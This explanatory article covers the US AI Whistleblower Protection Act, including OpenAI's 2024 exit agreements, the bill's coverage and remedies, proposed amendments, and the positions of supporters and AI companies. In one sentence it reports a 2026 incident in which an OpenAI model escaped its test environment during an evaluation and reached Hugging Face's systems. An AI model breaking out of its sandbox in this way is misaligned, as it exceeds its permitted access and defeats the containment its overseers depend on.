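# Support and opposition around the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792)

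## How OpenAI's exit agreements led to a federal bill, 2024 to May 2025

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would bar employers from punishing workers who report certain dangers, legal violations or security lapses connected with artificial intelligence (AI). Members of both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, as S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House of Representatives. As of early December 2026 it has not become law.

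A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone able to act on it. Retaliation means punishing the worker for that report, for example by firing, demoting, threatening or blacklisting them. Congress has passed laws against retaliation for decades, usually for one industry at a time. The push for a law covering AI grew out of a dispute over the agreements that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign.

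### The exit agreements

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, pays its staff partly in equity, meaning a stake in the company. Such equity normally vests over time, which means that employees earn it in portions by staying, and vested equity counts as pay already earned. At a start-up, equity can be worth far more than salary.

On 17 May 2024, Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI was putting this earned pay at risk. Its exit agreement forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Piper noted that nondisclosure agreements, which are promises to keep company information secret, are common in Silicon Valley, but that threatening vested equity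 to enforce one is unusual. The ban on criticism, known as a non-disparagement agreement, would have covered criticism based entirely on public facts, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He valued the equity at stake at roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts it at about $2 million, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts it at nearly $2 million. Even after refusing to sign, he was still under confidentiality agreements, according to TIME.

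OpenAI retreated within a week. It first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. People close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in a post that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post, in which Altman said that the company had never used the provision and that he had not known about it but should have. Vox then obtained company documents. According to Gizmodo's summary, they bore the signatures of Altman and other senior executives and used equity as leverage over former employees. Altman's signature does not prove that he read every clause, but the documents made his claim of ignorance harder to accept.

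On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to a message quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo could therefore keep the stake he had been ready to give up. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement language from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, OpenAI's rival Anthropic later dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements too.

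No court or regulator forced any of this. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage, and Bullock and Arnold stress that OpenAI's promise did not change the law. OpenAI or any competitor could still write similar terms.

### A Right to Warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Seven signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar, Neel Nanda, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six signed anonymously, four of them while still working at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

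The signatories put four requests to the companies:

- Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- Set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- Support open criticism, including in public, so long as trade secrets stay protected.
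- Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request was the most far-reaching, but the signatories accepted that once a proper anonymous channel existed, employees should try it before going public. The bill that followed a year later is narrower, protecting reports to government and inside the company but not disclosures to the press.

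All four requests were for voluntary commitments. The signatories' argument that existing law could not help them mattered more for Congress. They said that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who represented the group without charge, made the same point to the New York Times. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company already had ways for employees to express concerns, including an anonymous hotline. This only partly addressed the signatories' complaint that confidentiality agreements left them free to speak only to the companies that might be failing to act.

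### The SEC complaint and Grassley's letter

The dispute reached federal regulators that summer. One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor-protection law. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, then wrote to the SEC's chair in a letter dated 1 July 2024. The Washington Post made the letter public on 13 July.

The same day, the whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, alleged in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. It also alleged that employees had to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements themselves confidential, and give up the payments that Congress created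 to reward whistleblowers. The firm wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a nondisclosure agreement, make the company tell past and current staff of their right to report, and fine it for each improper agreement.

These were accusations by one side's lawyers, although the firm's release calls them "documented violations". Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists SEC Rule 21F-17(a) among the legal grounds for them. The rule forbids companies to impede people from communicating with the SEC about possible securities violations, and the article notes that the SEC's rules apply to privately held as well as listed companies. Because the rule concerns only securities law, it is of little use to an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but has no reason to think that anyone has misled investors.

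Whistleblowers had also given the letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements* quoted Grassley as saying that OpenAI's policies appeared to have a "chilling effect" on the right to speak up. Grassley's staff asked the company for records on 19 July and again on 29 July. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman directly and requested answers by 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and could supply the new versions, and how many SEC investigations it had faced. He also asked how many employees had sought since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had allowed each disclosure. This last question was central to the complaint, because a record of permissions granted and refused would show that OpenAI required employees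 to get permission.

OpenAI replied publicly in a Washington Post report, reprinted by the Portland Press Herald as *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). A spokesperson said that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local government agency, and that in May the company had voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees. OpenAI also published its policy on raising concerns, which lists the SEC and the California attorney general among the agencies staff may report to.

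The reply described the policy then in force but did not address the allegation that earlier contracts had required employees to get consent before going to the authorities. The word "all" was also too strong. A day earlier, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had answered a separate letter from five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and his answer kept OpenAI's exception for mutual agreements (NDTV, 2024). At the time of the Post's report, Grassley's spokesperson said the company had not yet provided the employment documents the senator's staff had requested.

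### The gap in existing law

The signatories worried mainly about the reach of the law, which better contracts at OpenAI would not have changed. The United States has no single federal statute that protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has legislated sector by sector, and Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* cites laws for nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. Luskin supports the bill and was the press contact for Kohn's firm when the SEC complaint became public, but the legislative history is not in dispute. Some of these laws cover reports of more than illegal acts. Railroad workers, for example, are protected when they report hazardous safety or security conditions (Bullock and Arnold), but workers at AI companies had no comparable protection.

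The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. That standard protects an engineer who tests AI models for a government agency, but not one who runs the same tests at OpenAI.

State law fills only part of the gap. Bullock and Arnold consider California's general whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for people at the leading AI companies, but it covers only reports of legal violations. Most other states have the same limit, though Sayidali and colleagues note that New York is an exception. California added SB 53, a narrower law on catastrophic AI risks, only after Grassley and his colleagues had introduced the bill.

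How much this matters depends on how often a serious AI danger would also be a crime or a regulatory breach. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company whose internal tests show that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to keep up with competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model, and publicly misdescribes the test results. A prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but until then it is far from clear that the company has broken any law. It is therefore doubtful that an employee fired for quietly telling a government agency would have any legal remedy.

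In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week to meet a May launch date, despite employees' concerns and a safety pledge the company had made to the White House a year before. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The pledge was voluntary, and an employee who reported the rush would have struggled to name a statute that it violated. Sayidali and colleagues raise the same problem about an incident in 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

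The law is unclear, and supporters of the bill sometimes put the point more strongly than the law warrants. Gantt, a Harvard law student who favours the bill, notes that an employee fired for disclosing a serious risk might win a claim for wrongful termination in violation of public policy. Bullock and Arnold think a company might fail if it tried to enforce a sweeping nondisclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower. But a lawyer would make these arguments only after the worker had been fired or sued. Someone deciding whether to report knows they face those risks but can't be sure the arguments would succeed, and many people would presumably keep quiet.

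### Introduction in Congress

Grassley introduced the Senate bill on 15 May 2025. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists five original cosponsors: Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Schatz, and Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri. With Grassley, that made three senators from each party. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, both of California, led the companion bill, which U.S. Congress records under the same date.

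The sponsors tied the bill to the events of 2024. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office blamed AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements for a "chilling effect" on disclosures to the government. Grassley had used the same phrase about OpenAI the previous July, and his office cited the letter to Altman as background. Senator Chris Coons's office gave the same reason in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Coons added a broader one, that technology companies know much more about the risks of their products than regulators and independent researchers do.

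Grassley would have been a likely sponsor even without the leaked letter, because he had dealt with problems like OpenAI's contracts before. In 1986 he worked on modernising the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud and keep a share of the money recovered. In his letter to Altman, he said he had objected for more than a decade to nondisclosure agreements that silence employees, and cited his complaints about federal agencies from 2014 and 2017.

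A companion bill has the same or nearly the same text as a bill in the other chamber. It lets the House and Senate work on a proposal at the same time, but both must pass identical wording before it can go to the president. Each chamber refers a new bill to a committee that handles its subject. The committee can hold hearings, amend the text and send it to the full chamber for a vote, or it can take no action, which is how most bills end. The Senate sent S.1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley chaired a different committee, Judiciary, so he could not schedule a committee vote on his own bill. Like any bill, both versions will lapse if they have not become law when the two-year Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

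## What the bill would protect, and where its wording is disputed

The Senate text of the bill is short, with a list of definitions followed by a single operative section that forbids retaliation, sets out how workers can bring claims, and stops contracts from taking the new rights away. The House text matches it on these points. Much of the enforcement wording is nearly identical to a provision in the U.S. Code that protects people who report money laundering, and the Labor Department has already explained how it applies that provision. The definitions are mostly new, so it is harder to predict how courts would read them.

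### Who could report, and about what

The bill protects a "covered individual", meaning a current or former employee or independent contractor. The employer can be any business that pays this person for work, whether or not it develops AI. Lawyers at Fisher Phillips, a firm that advises employers, warned in June 2025 that the bill could cover every company using AI tools. The text supports that reading. A bank employee who told a regulator that the bank's lending software broke federal anti-discrimination law could claim the same protection as a researcher at OpenAI. The bill makes an exception for common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors and map navigation.

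Workers could report two kinds of problem. One is an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. Keeping a company's best model on a badly guarded server would count, but a flaw that let users trick the model into writing malware would not, because nobody would be acquiring the technology. Summaries often miss this distinction. Financier Worldwide's *Warn without fear* (2025), for example, describes protection for people who report "safety vulnerabilities", which a reader would take to include the malware case. The definition also excludes thefts of older, less capable models, but a worker who reports a theft risk it covers would not have to show that the theft would endanger anyone.

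The bill would protect workers who report most safety problems only if the problem qualifies as an "AI violation". This term covers any breach of federal law connected with AI and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. So a worker could be protected for reporting a serious danger even if the company had broken no law. Bullock and Arnold think that fears of highly speculative future harms would probably not qualify.

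Luskin wants the definition to include a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols. Under the current bill, such a failure counts only if it also breaks federal law or leaves a serious danger without a proper response. An employee who complained about a rushed safety test would have to explain what danger the company was neglecting.

The bill also protects workers who report conduct they "reasonably believe" to be a vulnerability or violation, even if they turn out to be wrong. *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025) explains how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation complaints, interprets similar wording. Under that interpretation, the worker must actually hold the belief, and it must be reasonable for someone with the same training and experience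 who knows the same facts. Courts applying comparable laws have protected people whose beliefs were reasonable but mistaken.

### Who may receive a report

The bill would protect workers who report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports within the company to a supervisor, or to anyone else working for the employer who the worker reasonably believes has the authority to investigate or act. People who testify or help in official investigations would be protected too. The bill would not protect reports to journalists, campaign groups or the public.

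The money-laundering law limits protected reports to "Federal" agencies. The AI bill omits that word, so a report to a state regulator probably qualifies too. No single office would have the job of receiving AI reports, although LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* recommends a hotline or designated office, partly to reassure companies that the government will handle their secrets securely. (LawAI is the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank.)

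The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, which may also exclude some disclosures of trade secrets. As LawAI explains, the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets to government officials in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who discloses a trade secret to warn an agency about a danger that breaks no law might not have this immunity. An employer could then argue that the disclosure was unlawful and so unprotected by the bill. A court might well reject that argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but an explicit immunity would be safer.

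### From complaint to court

A worker who suffers retaliation would first have to file a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill adopts the procedure in 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), which Congress wrote for airline workers. The statutory text in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* gives the worker 90 days from the retaliation to file. OSHA applies the same deadline under the money-laundering law, counting from when the worker learns of the employer's decision or reasonably should have.

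The 90-day deadline is easy to miss because the bill incorporates it by reference without stating it. The bill states only the limits for lawsuits, which are three, six and ten years. The analysis *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), written for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, also lists only those limits. But a worker can sue only after filing with the Labor Department, so someone who misses the 90-day deadline will probably lose the chance to do either.

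The complaint must give some evidence that the report was a "contributing factor" in the retaliation, meaning that it affected the decision in some way, alone or alongside other reasons. OSHA accepts that timing may be enough at this stage, for instance if the worker was fired shortly after the report. The employer can defeat the claim only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The worker faces a lower standard at a hearing, and must show that the report more likely than not contributed. The worker does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

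OSHA then has 60 days to investigate. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the worker, it issues a preliminary order, which normally puts the worker back in the job at once. Either side has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing before one of the department's administrative law judges. An objection does not suspend the reinstatement.

If the department has made no final decision after 180 days, and the worker has not delayed the case in bad faith, the worker can sue in federal court, where either side can have a jury. Contested cases would often last that long, since the department has up to 120 days after the hearing just to rule. But the department's position is that once it issues a final decision, even a late one, the worker can no longer start a lawsuit and would have to ask a court of appeals to review the decision instead.

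The time limits for a lawsuit are badly drafted. A worker may not sue more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after discovering the important facts, and never after ten years. Gitau and colleagues take the deadline to be the later of the first two dates. Read literally, the sentence suggests that missing either date ends the claim. But the ten-year limit would then be pointless, because the six-year limit would always expire first, so their reading is probably the better one. Even so, a worker who knew the facts from the start would take a risk by waiting more than three years.

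A worker who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including legal costs. The department or court could add any other appropriate remedy. The bill offers no reward for the report itself, unlike the money-laundering law, which pays successful whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the government collects in large cases.

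A worker could not waive these rights by contract, and an employer could not force the worker into arbitration, a private alternative to court, before the worker sought relief. Unlike the money-laundering law, the bill has no clause expressly preserving workers' rights under other federal and state laws.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case simplified from Bullock and Arnold, an engineer at an AI company finds that users can easily get around a new model's safeguards against cyberattacks. The engineer reports this, and the company fires them.

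The engineer would have to argue that the weak safeguards were a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, because the report does not describe an AI security vulnerability and may not describe a breach of federal law. It does not describe a security vulnerability because nobody is stealing the model. Test results would help show that the engineer's belief was reasonable if they showed that the model could carry out damaging attacks once a user got past the safeguards.

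If it was, the outcome depends on who received the report and who employs the person making it:

| Recipient | Employee of the AI company | Evaluator employed by an outside testing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Their own supervisor | Protection | Protection against the testing firm only |
| A senator | Protection | Protection against the testing firm only |
| A reporter | No protection | No protection |

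The evaluator's protection is limited because the bill restrains only an employer that pays the worker, which here is the testing firm. The firm could not fire the evaluator for telling a senator about the AI company's model, but the bill would not stop the AI company from cutting off the evaluator's access or asking the firm to put someone else on the project. The evaluator would also have no protection for a report to the AI company's safety team, because the bill covers internal reports only when they go to people who work for the evaluator's own employer. A freelance evaluator whom the AI company paid directly would have the same protection as its employees.

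### The changes AIWI and CARMA want

Gitau and colleagues published their proposed amendments on 15 July 2026. They want Congress to pass the bill and think it does most of what a strong whistleblower law should, but they would change some important wording.

Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" so that a worker could report a substantial and specific danger whatever the company had done about it. The law protecting federal employees has no such condition. They argue that whistleblowers would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that courts would need years to settle what "appropriately" means. Meanwhile, a company could cite any response, however cosmetic, to claim that the worker had no protection.

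The reasonable-belief clause partly addresses this concern. The engineer in the example would have to prove only that it was reasonable to think the safeguards were inadequate, not that they were. A cosmetic fix should not defeat the claim if a competent engineer could see that it was cosmetic. The disputed wording would do more harm if another team was handling the problem confidentially and the engineer could not tell how well it was doing so.

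The phrase also creates a timing problem, which Gitau and colleagues do not raise. An employee who discovers a danger and tells a supervisor that afternoon is reporting it before the company has had a chance to respond, so there may be no failure to report yet. Read strictly, the bill might not protect the prompt internal warnings that a company should want. Deleting the phrase would solve this, but it would also protect people who told the government about dangers their company was already handling well. Companies might reasonably dislike that, though it seems a modest drawback when the recipients are officials.

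**Equity.** Gitau and colleagues want double back pay to include equity explicitly. They cite self-reported data that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Suppose the engineer in the example earned that much, half of it in equity, and won the case after a year out of work. These figures are illustrative, and leave out interest, other damages and any earnings from a new job, which OSHA takes into account when it calculates back pay:

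| How the decision treats equity | Calculation | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes it | 2 × $278,500 | $557,000 |
| Includes it in double back pay | 2 × $557,000 | $1,114,000 |

A court could also award the lost equity as ordinary damages without doubling it, which would put the total in between, at $835,500.

The bill does not exclude equity, and Gitau and colleagues accept that its current wording probably allows workers to recover it. OSHA's guidance on the money-laundering law lists bonuses and lost contributions to profit-sharing plans as possible parts of back pay, but does not mention shares. Court decisions on unvested equity are few and inconsistent, so the amendment would resolve a real uncertainty.

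The case for it is weaker than Gitau and colleagues suggest, though. They warn that the remedy would cover only 20 to 30 per cent of the harm, but on their own pay data, doubling the salary alone would roughly replace a year's total pay. Their percentage could be right for someone who lost several years of unvested shares, or shares that had risen sharply in value, and senior staff are the most likely to be in that position.

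**Outside evaluators.** They would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They would also widen the definition of an employer to include a company that can influence the person's work under a contract, even if it doesn't pay them. Both changes are necessary because, if Congress only added evaluators to the list of covered individuals, the AI company would still not count as their employer. LawAI also recommends protecting outside testers because they are well placed to discover new risks.

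Grassley has dealt with a similar gap before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud, but the Labor Department interpreted it narrowly. Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who had written the provision, complained that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases had been dismissed as a result, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

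**Visas.** Many AI workers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship, so losing the job can mean having to leave the country. The bill's ban on discriminating "in any other manner" could cover an employer that withdrew sponsorship in retaliation, so Gitau and colleagues go too far when they say the bill leaves this threat untouched. But the bill gives the worker no right to stay while the case continues. Their amendment would provide work authorisation and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. They modelled it on the POWER Act, which is also only a proposal.

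They also want to let the government seek a court order protecting a worker's job during the case, because they say the bill offers relief only to people who have already won. They overlook the preliminary reinstatement that the bill borrows from the airline law. The extra power could still be useful, since OSHA believes courts can enforce preliminary orders but acknowledges that some courts have disagreed.

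**Agreements that deter reports.** The bill would make any contract term that took away a worker's rights under it unenforceable, but would not forbid employers to include such terms. An employee who did not know the term was unenforceable might sign and stay silent. Gitau and colleagues propose banning agreements that workers could reasonably understand as restricting protected reports, on the model of the SEC's Rule 21F-17. LawAI considers a ban possible but thinks making the agreements unenforceable would be less controversial.

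The bill would therefore have only a limited effect on an exit agreement like OpenAI's. The company could not use the agreement to punish a former employee for reporting an AI violation to a senator. It could still ask people to sign, and the bill would not stop it from enforcing the agreement's ban on criticism against someone who talked to a newspaper, although another law might. The proposed ban on deterrent agreements would not prevent that enforcement either, unless Congress also protected public disclosures.

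Gitau and colleagues propose several smaller amendments. One would extend the bill to AI-related state laws. As written, the bill would probably protect a worker who reported a breach of federal law to a California regulator, but it would not protect one who reported a breach of California's AI law unless the breach also involved a failure to deal with a serious danger. Other amendments would protect people who help a colleague report or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal, and would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer showed otherwise.

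On top of compensation, they want fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, and prison sentences for managers who knowingly retaliate. The bill has no penalties of this kind. They point out that a $600,000 payout means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation.

Gitau and colleagues propose protecting workers who go public after earlier reports produced no adequate action within a reasonable time. The protection would also apply if a worker reasonably believed that there was an imminent and serious danger, or that official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. It would not cover disclosures of classified information. They acknowledge that letting employees go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States, though other countries protect some such disclosures.

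The main argument against this amendment is that it could expose trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold support the bill's short list of recipients because a broader law might let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors. LawAI adds that companies would invest less in research if rivals could quickly obtain the results, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. In the example, a newspaper article might tell attackers how to get around the company's safeguards, while a senator could press the company to fix them without revealing those details.

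The three conditions reduce this risk but do not remove it. A worker at a company with a history of punishing critics could often claim a reasonable fear of retaliation and go straight to the press. A company's most valuable technical secrets are also usually not classified. An amendment that also excluded trade secrets and instructions for misuse would answer most of the objection, and workers could still tell the public about a danger that both the company and the government had ignored.

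## Who backed the bill, and how AI companies responded

Six advocacy groups endorsed the bill when Grassley introduced it, and a broader coalition backed it within a month. AI companies have said much less about it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each called for federal whistleblower protection, but in general terms and without mentioning the bill.

### The coalition behind the bill

Senator Chris Coons's office named the first six supporters. The National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and The Anti-Fraud Coalition work on whistleblowing and fraud, while Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy work on AI policy. In the release from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, the head of the Center for AI Policy called the bill "well-drafted", but its deadlines for lawsuits are muddled.

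In June 2025, 22 organisations wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the committee holding the Senate bill. Senator Chuck Grassley's office published the list of signatories. All of the original six signed except the Center for AI Policy. The other signatories included the National Consumers League, labour groups such as the National Employment Law Project, youth groups such as the Young People's Alliance, and technology policy groups such as Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy & Technology.

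The signatories argued that insiders, rather than regulators, had repeatedly been among the first to warn about the technologies they were building. Much of what those insiders disclosed was dangerous but not yet illegal, and the Right to Warn signatories had complained about the same gap a year earlier. The groups also told Cassidy that Congress needs whistleblowers in order to do its oversight. Lee (2025) quotes this passage in *Tech Safety Groups Urge Congress to Pass the AI Whistleblower Bill*, written for the National Whistleblower Center. The groups did not discuss the bill's wording or answer possible objections.

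These groups want different things from AI policy. Groups worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and groups worried about chatbots harming teenagers can both support the bill because it lets workers report any sufficiently serious danger. But the list includes no AI companies or business associations. Signing a letter also takes little effort, and most of the signatories already campaign for stronger whistleblower law or tighter rules on technology companies.

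The National Whistleblower Center has campaigned for the bill longer. It asked supporters to write to Congress as soon as the bill appeared, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill*, and still listed the bill first among its campaigns in October 2026. Its board chair, Stephen Kohn, is also the lawyer who represented the anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers before the SEC. The center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page shares much of its text with Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, so the two are hardly independent endorsements. Lawyers who represent whistleblowers would also gain work from the bill, since an employer that lost would pay the worker's legal costs.

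Supporters cite the record of older whistleblower programmes. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto say whistleblower tips accounted for around 70 per cent of the civil fraud money the federal government recovered between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. Bullock and Arnold note that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. These figures are good evidence that insiders know things regulators don't, but weaker evidence for this bill, because both programmes pay people for successful reports and the bill would only protect them from punishment.

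The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *TAF Coalition Statement on AI Whistleblower Protection Act* also says that insiders could protect investors by reporting misconduct. Under the bill, a worker who reported that an AI company had deceived investors would be covered only if the deception counted as an AI violation.

Gitau and colleagues back the bill but would prefer a stronger version. In Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation doubted that a law framed around public health would clearly cover unfamiliar risks, such as AI systems that are unusually good at persuading people. The bill also covers public safety and national security, which helps, but a worker would still have to describe a specific danger.

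### Former OpenAI staff

Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his equity rather than sign OpenAI's exit agreement, spoke about the need for the bill at National Whistleblower Day 2025. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto quote him, without giving the occasion, as saying that he and his wife had worried about whether they were "legally in the clear", a separate concern from losing money or facing retaliation. He thought a law that plainly allowed people to speak would help a lot, however the courts later applied it.

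Kokotajlo also wanted employees to be able to keep their jobs and quietly talk to regulators, instead of having to choose between staying silent and quitting to go public. The bill is designed for that situation. It might do less about the legal worry, because companies could still write restrictive terms into their contracts. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements deter reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

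Kokotajlo is the only former AI employee the law firm quotes in support of the bill. Twelve other people signed the Right to Warn letter with him, but they did so eleven months before the bill existed, so their signatures are not endorsements of it.

Supporters also cite a more recent case. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

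These accounts do not establish why OpenAI fired her, and Sayidali and colleagues acknowledge that retaliation would be hard to prove. The bill would make it easier to prove, because the timing of the firing might be enough to start an investigation and the burden of proof could later shift to OpenAI.

She would first have to show that her objections concerned something the bill covers, not just a disagreement over the launch. Even then, OpenAI could win if it had strong evidence of the discrimination it alleged.

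### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

In June 2025 Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial pushback from industry, though they warned that opponents might yet speak up. That still appears to be true of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have since asked Congress for protections that overlap with the bill's. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, contains a one-sentence clause on whistleblowers. Anthropic (2026) included a slightly longer one in a policy framework eight days later. Both proposals differ from the bill:

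| | The bill | OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could report | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees | Employees and contractors internally; any "persons" to government |
| Which companies | Any business that pays the worker | Not specified in the clause | The largest AI developers |
| What they could report | Breaches of federal law, mishandled serious dangers, theft risks | Severe risks, safety failures, critical safety incidents, breaches of law | Compliance concerns and serious public safety risks |
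| Contracts restricting reports | Unenforceable | Not mentioned | Prohibited |
| Remedies for workers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI's clause leaves most of the hard questions open. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest parts of the company's plan to turn into law, because Congress can copy from existing statutes. But Khan points out that OpenAI does not define "severe risk" or its other categories precisely enough to decide a retaliation case. The bill's phrase "appropriately respond" is similarly imprecise, though its standard for the danger itself is well established.

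OpenAI also presented the clause as part of a larger package in which Congress would override state laws on the same risks. A company could support that package and still have doubts about a separate whistleblower bill. In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company expects to support federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but he mentioned neither whistleblowers nor the bill.

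Anthropic's proposal is stronger than the bill in some respects. It would require companies to run anonymous internal reporting channels and bar them from using contracts to restrict reports to the government. The contract ban resembles an amendment that Gitau and colleagues want. The proposal's use of the word "persons" might also cover outside evaluators, whom the bill protects only against the firm that pays them. The proposal would also keep existing federal and state protections.

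But Anthropic would apply its proposed rules only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules would not protect an engineer at a small start-up or a bank employee who reported unlawful lending software. Anthropic's request for whistleblower law is more detailed than OpenAI's, but it is not an endorsement of S.1792 or H.R.3460.

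### The rest of the industry

It is unclear where Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI stand on the bill. Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, about their approach to whistleblowing and whether they would publish AI whistleblowing policies, but neither replied.

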